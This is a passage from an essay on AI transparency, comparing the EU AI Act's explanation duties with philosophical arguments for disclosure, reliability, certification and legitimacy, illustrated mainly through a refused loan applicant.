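Article 86 gives affected people a right that the draft lacked, so the criticism that the Act informs only users is now weaker. The criticism that explanation has replaced disclosure still holds for everyone except the authorities. Providers must register most high-risk systems in a public database, but each entry contains only the provider's own short description of the system's data and logic. Authorities must also protect trade secrets and source code, so most of what they see does not become public.

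Busuioc and colleagues also objected that no outsider checks whether the explanations are accurate. That is now only partly true. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some systems directly, order companies to give it access to their systems and explanations of them, and fine those that mislead it. An official can then compare the explanations with the systems. However, no rule requires anyone to make this comparison for the letter a refused applicant receives, and most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance before selling them. Gyevnar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the draft offered little guidance on certifying a system's transparency. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties, partly because the standards were still missing.

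## Disclosure, explanation or proven reliability

European law mostly gives a refused loan applicant an explanation. If nobody fully understands the lender's neural network, lawmakers could instead require the lender to publish material that outsiders can assess, or to prove that the network predicts repayment well. Philosophers have defended all three approaches, and much of their disagreement comes from having different uses in mind.

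### Openness that people can assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long doubted that openness alone leads people to trust the right institutions. In *Trust and Transparency*, a 2002 BBC lecture, she argued that openness can add to the ways institutions deceive the public. In a passage quoted by C. Thi Nguyen, she warns that people who expect their words to become public may distort the truth, and that employers and head teachers may write bland references.

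She also thinks that more trust is the wrong aim. In her contribution to *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), she gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who swindled hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His clients trusted him too much. People need *well-placed* trust, which goes to those who deserve it, and well-placed mistrust of everyone else. To place trust well, they have to judge whether an institution is honest, competent and reliable in the relevant matter. Disclosure only makes material public, often in a form that people with little time or knowledge cannot use to make that judgement. An honest lender and a dishonest one could both publish ten million weights, and the applicant could not tell from them which lender was honest.

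O'Neill sat on the working group for the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), in which Britain's academy of sciences turned this idea into a standard for research data. The group cites her for the view that mere disclosure has very little value. It asks for "intelligent openness", which means that data must be:

- *accessible*, so that people can readily find them;
- *intelligible* to those who want to understand or scrutinise them, which may take different versions for different audiences;
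- *assessable*, so that people can judge whether a claim is speculation or rests on evidence, how competent its source is, who paid for the work and who has a conflict of interest;
- *usable* by others, often for a new purpose, which requires background information on how the researchers collected and treated the data.

The lender's scorecard would be accessible if the lender published it on its website, and intelligible if it used "late payments" instead of "code K7". But an applicant could understand every line and still not know whether the scorecard is any good. To make it assessable, the lender would also have to disclose how many past borrowers with each score repaid, who tested the scorecard, and whether the lender earns more by steering refused applicants to a more expensive loan.

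Two cases from 2011 show what this kind of openness can achieve. A strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg, infecting about 4,000 people and killing more than 50. Scientists released a draft of its genome under an open licence, and within a week researchers had filed two dozen reports on it, in time to help contain the outbreak. Later that year, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured particles that seemed to travel faster than light, and published their results in unprecedented detail. More than 200 papers tried to explain or debunk the finding, many by questioning the timing. The team then reported faults in a cable and in its master clock. Outsiders could suspect the timing from the published results, but finding the faulty cable presumably required access to the equipment.

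The readers in both cases were specialists. The Royal Society admits that only an expert is likely to be able to judge a source's competence, and that everyone else, including scientists in other fields, has to rely on peer review. This is hard to reconcile with its principle of "take nobody's word for it". Under assessable openness, most applicants would have to trust reviewers instead of the lender, which helps if the reviewers are independent.

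Preparing data properly is also expensive. In *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a member of the working group put the cost at between 1 and 10 percent of research funding, and the Royal Society expects that preparing data for the public takes far more effort than preparing them for fellow specialists. Researchers may benefit in return, since among 85 cancer trials, those with public data received 69 percent more citations. A lender would get no such reward, so a law would probably have to compel it to do the same.

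### Reliability in place of understanding

If the applicant has to rely on reviewers anyway, she might ask them only whether the system works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this approach for computer simulations, which they call *computational reliabilism*. It builds on an older theory in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For instance, people are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about optics. The evidence that a simulation is reliable comes from checks on the program and its results (verification and validation), tests of the results' robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

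Juan Durán later extended the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025). Durán argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm's outputs are true most of the time across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so reliability is more than a track record. Evidence for it comes from technical tests, the scientific practice around the algorithm and the judgement of a research community. He compares a reliable algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

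Durán contrasts this with mere accuracy, using the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, including some 1,120 of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán still holds that facial features do not justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurately the network sorts the photos.

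Durán is right to reject the network, but his verdict depends on knowing that a face is the only evidence it uses. If a lender published only an accuracy figure, nobody could object to its network on similar grounds. Reliabilism therefore reduces how much people need to understand, but it does not remove the need for disclosure.

In a well-known 2019 argument for reliability, the philosopher Alex John London compared AI with medicine. As Taylor (2023) reports in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, London points out that many clinical recommendations, whether or not they involve AI, have strong evidence behind them but no good explanation. A patient choosing between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons would presumably want the one that works better.

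Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, replies that her choice is reasonable because medicine has special features. Researchers can test the treatment in randomised trials, patients in a well-run health system have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want her to recover. These features are often missing elsewhere. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

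Lending has the same problem. The lender sees whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Its network could reject thousands of good borrowers without any of these errors appearing in its record. The lender could measure these errors by lending to a random sample of the people its network rejects, but it would lose money on those who did not repay.

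### Certificates instead of explanations

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers, propose replacing post-hoc explanations for users with expert certification of AI systems. The experts in each field would agree on standard tests, review the results, and record how accurate the predictions turned out to be. The proposal is modelled on medical prescriptions. Patients have safely taken paracetamol for decades although researchers do not completely understand how it works, and patients rely on their doctor and pharmacist without studying pharmacology. Users would rely on a certified AI system in the same way.

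Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explanations do little to protect people. They cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure using a deliberately biased AI model. Even with explanations, the model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

However, one of their own examples shows how certification could fail. Doctors relied too much on a sepsis prediction model that had learned the hospital's routines instead of the disease. Afroogh and colleagues blame the explanations that had reassured the doctors. But such a model could also pass a certification test at any hospital with similar routines, then fail at one where staff order blood tests at a different stage. A useful certificate would have to state the conditions it covers, and someone would have to work out which conditions to test. Research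 on the model's internals could help, and the proposal keeps such research for developers and scientists.

A certificate of reliability also doesn't help people plan. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a program called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to screen every applicant for a government job. The program is fair, trusted, and the most reliable method available, and applicants could have a second program check its decisions. They would still not know which degree to study for or what experience to get, and Vaassen concludes that this undermines their ability to shape their own lives.

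Vaassen's requirement is fairly modest. An applicant needs to know which causes affected her result and how changes in them would alter it, but she does not need to know the mechanism. A lender could therefore have its network certified and also tell each applicant what would have changed her result. His argument is a good reason not to replace explanations with certificates, but it does not count against using both. For credit scoring, the lender could avoid much of the difficulty by using an interpretable model, as Rudin demands.

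### Explanation as a condition of legitimate power

Lazar's main argument would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. He holds that many computer systems help *govern* people, meaning they settle, carry out or enforce the rules an institution works by. In his view, those who hold governing power must follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern. His *publicity requirement* adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that both conditions are met.

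Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, without keeping a record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, she cannot tell the constable from a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

The requirement is that officials be able to show which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision, and who authorised it. Nobody has to explain how a network works technically. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, people could see what was wrong without understanding a neural network. An automated system sent out thousands of demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, and a lawsuit revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not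 have applied.

Lazar thinks institutions owe such explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected. They need not explain every decision, as long as they can when asked. This duty might give our applicant less than the GDPR does, but it would give more to a consumer group that wanted to examine the scoring in advance. It is also unclear whether one private lender governs anybody, since an applicant can try another. A credit bureau whose score most lenders use comes much closer to governing applicants.

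Taylor doubts that anyone can meet such demands for many systems. In one of her examples, a mortgage applicant learns that her lack of a long loan history decided the outcome. Loan history might count because it shows how responsibly people borrow, or only because it goes with being well off. To judge whether the rule is fair, she needs to know which of these is the reason for it. But a network has no reasons, and Taylor compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on someone. The company behind the network has reasons but often keeps them secret.

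Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without finding out why. She mentions the British exam results of 2020, when calculated grades replaced exams during the pandemic. The calculation took account of how each school was expected to perform, which lowered the grades of students at weaker schools. Once people saw this pattern, they could object to it without tracing how the program had calculated any one student's grade.

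Outcomes are good evidence of harm to groups but much less useful to a single student who thinks her grade is wrong. Taylor concedes it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes people wanted explanations to serve, such as protecting individual autonomy. Lazar would add that good results do not make power legitimate, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

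The disagreement depends partly on whose reasons people are asking for. The network has no reason for counting loan history, but somebody at the lender chose to include it, decided what the network should predict and set the cutoff, and people can ask that person to defend those choices. Lazar makes a similar point about human officials, who can say what procedure they followed and what evidence they used without analysing their private motives. Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask for a company's reasons if it gave up its secrecy. Her argument is therefore strongest as advice on what to do until a law ends that secrecy.

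### What experts lose by explaining themselves

Having to explain a decision can also make it worse. C. Thi Nguyen broadens O'Neill's warning about deception, arguing that experts often act on reasons that only people with their training can recognise. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may drop those reasons and do only what outsiders will accept, or act on them anyway and give the public different ones.

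Suppose a patient's readings are normal, but he looks ill to an experienced doctor in a way she has learned to take seriously. Her hospital wants her to justify every scan with a reason a lay reviewer would accept. She may send him home, or she may order the scan and write "chest pain" on the form although he barely mentioned any. Similarly, a loan officer who has lent to farmers for twenty years might know that an overdrawn account in spring means little on a farm that sells its crop in autumn. If the lender's form covers only income, debts and late payments, he has to refuse a good borrower or find some figure on the form to justify the loan.

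The doctor's case supports C. Thi Nguyen's argument better than the loan officer's does. The argument depends on reasons that are hard to put into words, and the doctor may be unable to say what she noticed, even to a sympathetic listener. The loan officer's reason is easy to state plainly, so in that case the form is at fault.

The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot tell unspoken skill from prejudice. The loan officer might feel just as sure that people with a certain accent do not repay, and a rule that he must give a public reason would make it harder for him to act on that belief. C. Thi Nguyen accepts that the demand for public reasons helps to root out corruption and bias, but argues that it also does harm.

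Experts could instead answer to other experts, as scientists do in peer review. A senior colleague might see at once what worried the doctor. But colleagues can share a prejudice, so it would be safer to check results too. The hospital could count how often scans the doctor orders without explanation find a disease, and the lender could count how often borrowers repay when the officer makes an exception for them. This tests the experts' judgement without requiring them to explain it. But it takes many cases, and someone the officer refuses today cannot wait for the results.

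### Matching the demand to the purpose

To contest a loan refusal, an applicant needs to know what the system recorded about her and what would have changed the result, and she needs to reach somebody who can reverse it. The system's overall accuracy hardly matters to her, because an accurate system can still count a debt she has already repaid against her. She has no use for the model's weights, but somebody has to be able to check the lender's letter against the system.

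An auditor does need the system itself. She should be able to run invented files through it, see the data behind it and compare its results for different groups. A plain explanation is useful to her mainly as a claim to test. The Royal Society's standard suits an audit because the material only has to be intelligible and assessable to people with her training. Publishing the material, as Busuioc and colleagues recommend, would allow more people to audit the system. If the lender has a genuine trade secret, confidential access for an independent auditor is a reasonable second best. Outcomes can show her where to start, but they may not reveal a danger like the one in the pneumonia network.

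What scientists should demand depends on their question. A biologist who needs a protein's shape for her next experiment can use a prediction from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, if the system is reliable for proteins of that kind. If she wants to know why the protein folds that way, even a perfect prediction is not enough. Durán describes how a program called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It also displayed links between the drug and the proteins that help the virus enter cells, so researchers had a mechanism to investigate as well as a drug to try.

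Someone who only wants to rely on a tool doesn't need an explanation. A doctor who uses a program to read scans needs evidence that it works on patients like hers, a statement of where it is untested, and a way to report failures, so certification suits her well. An explanation could even do harm. Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence.

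The same program can serve more than one of these purposes. If the hospital also uses it to decide who gets a scarce treatment, a patient who misses out no longer shares the hospital's interest in its decision. Like the loan applicant, she can reasonably ask for the reason as well as the certificate.
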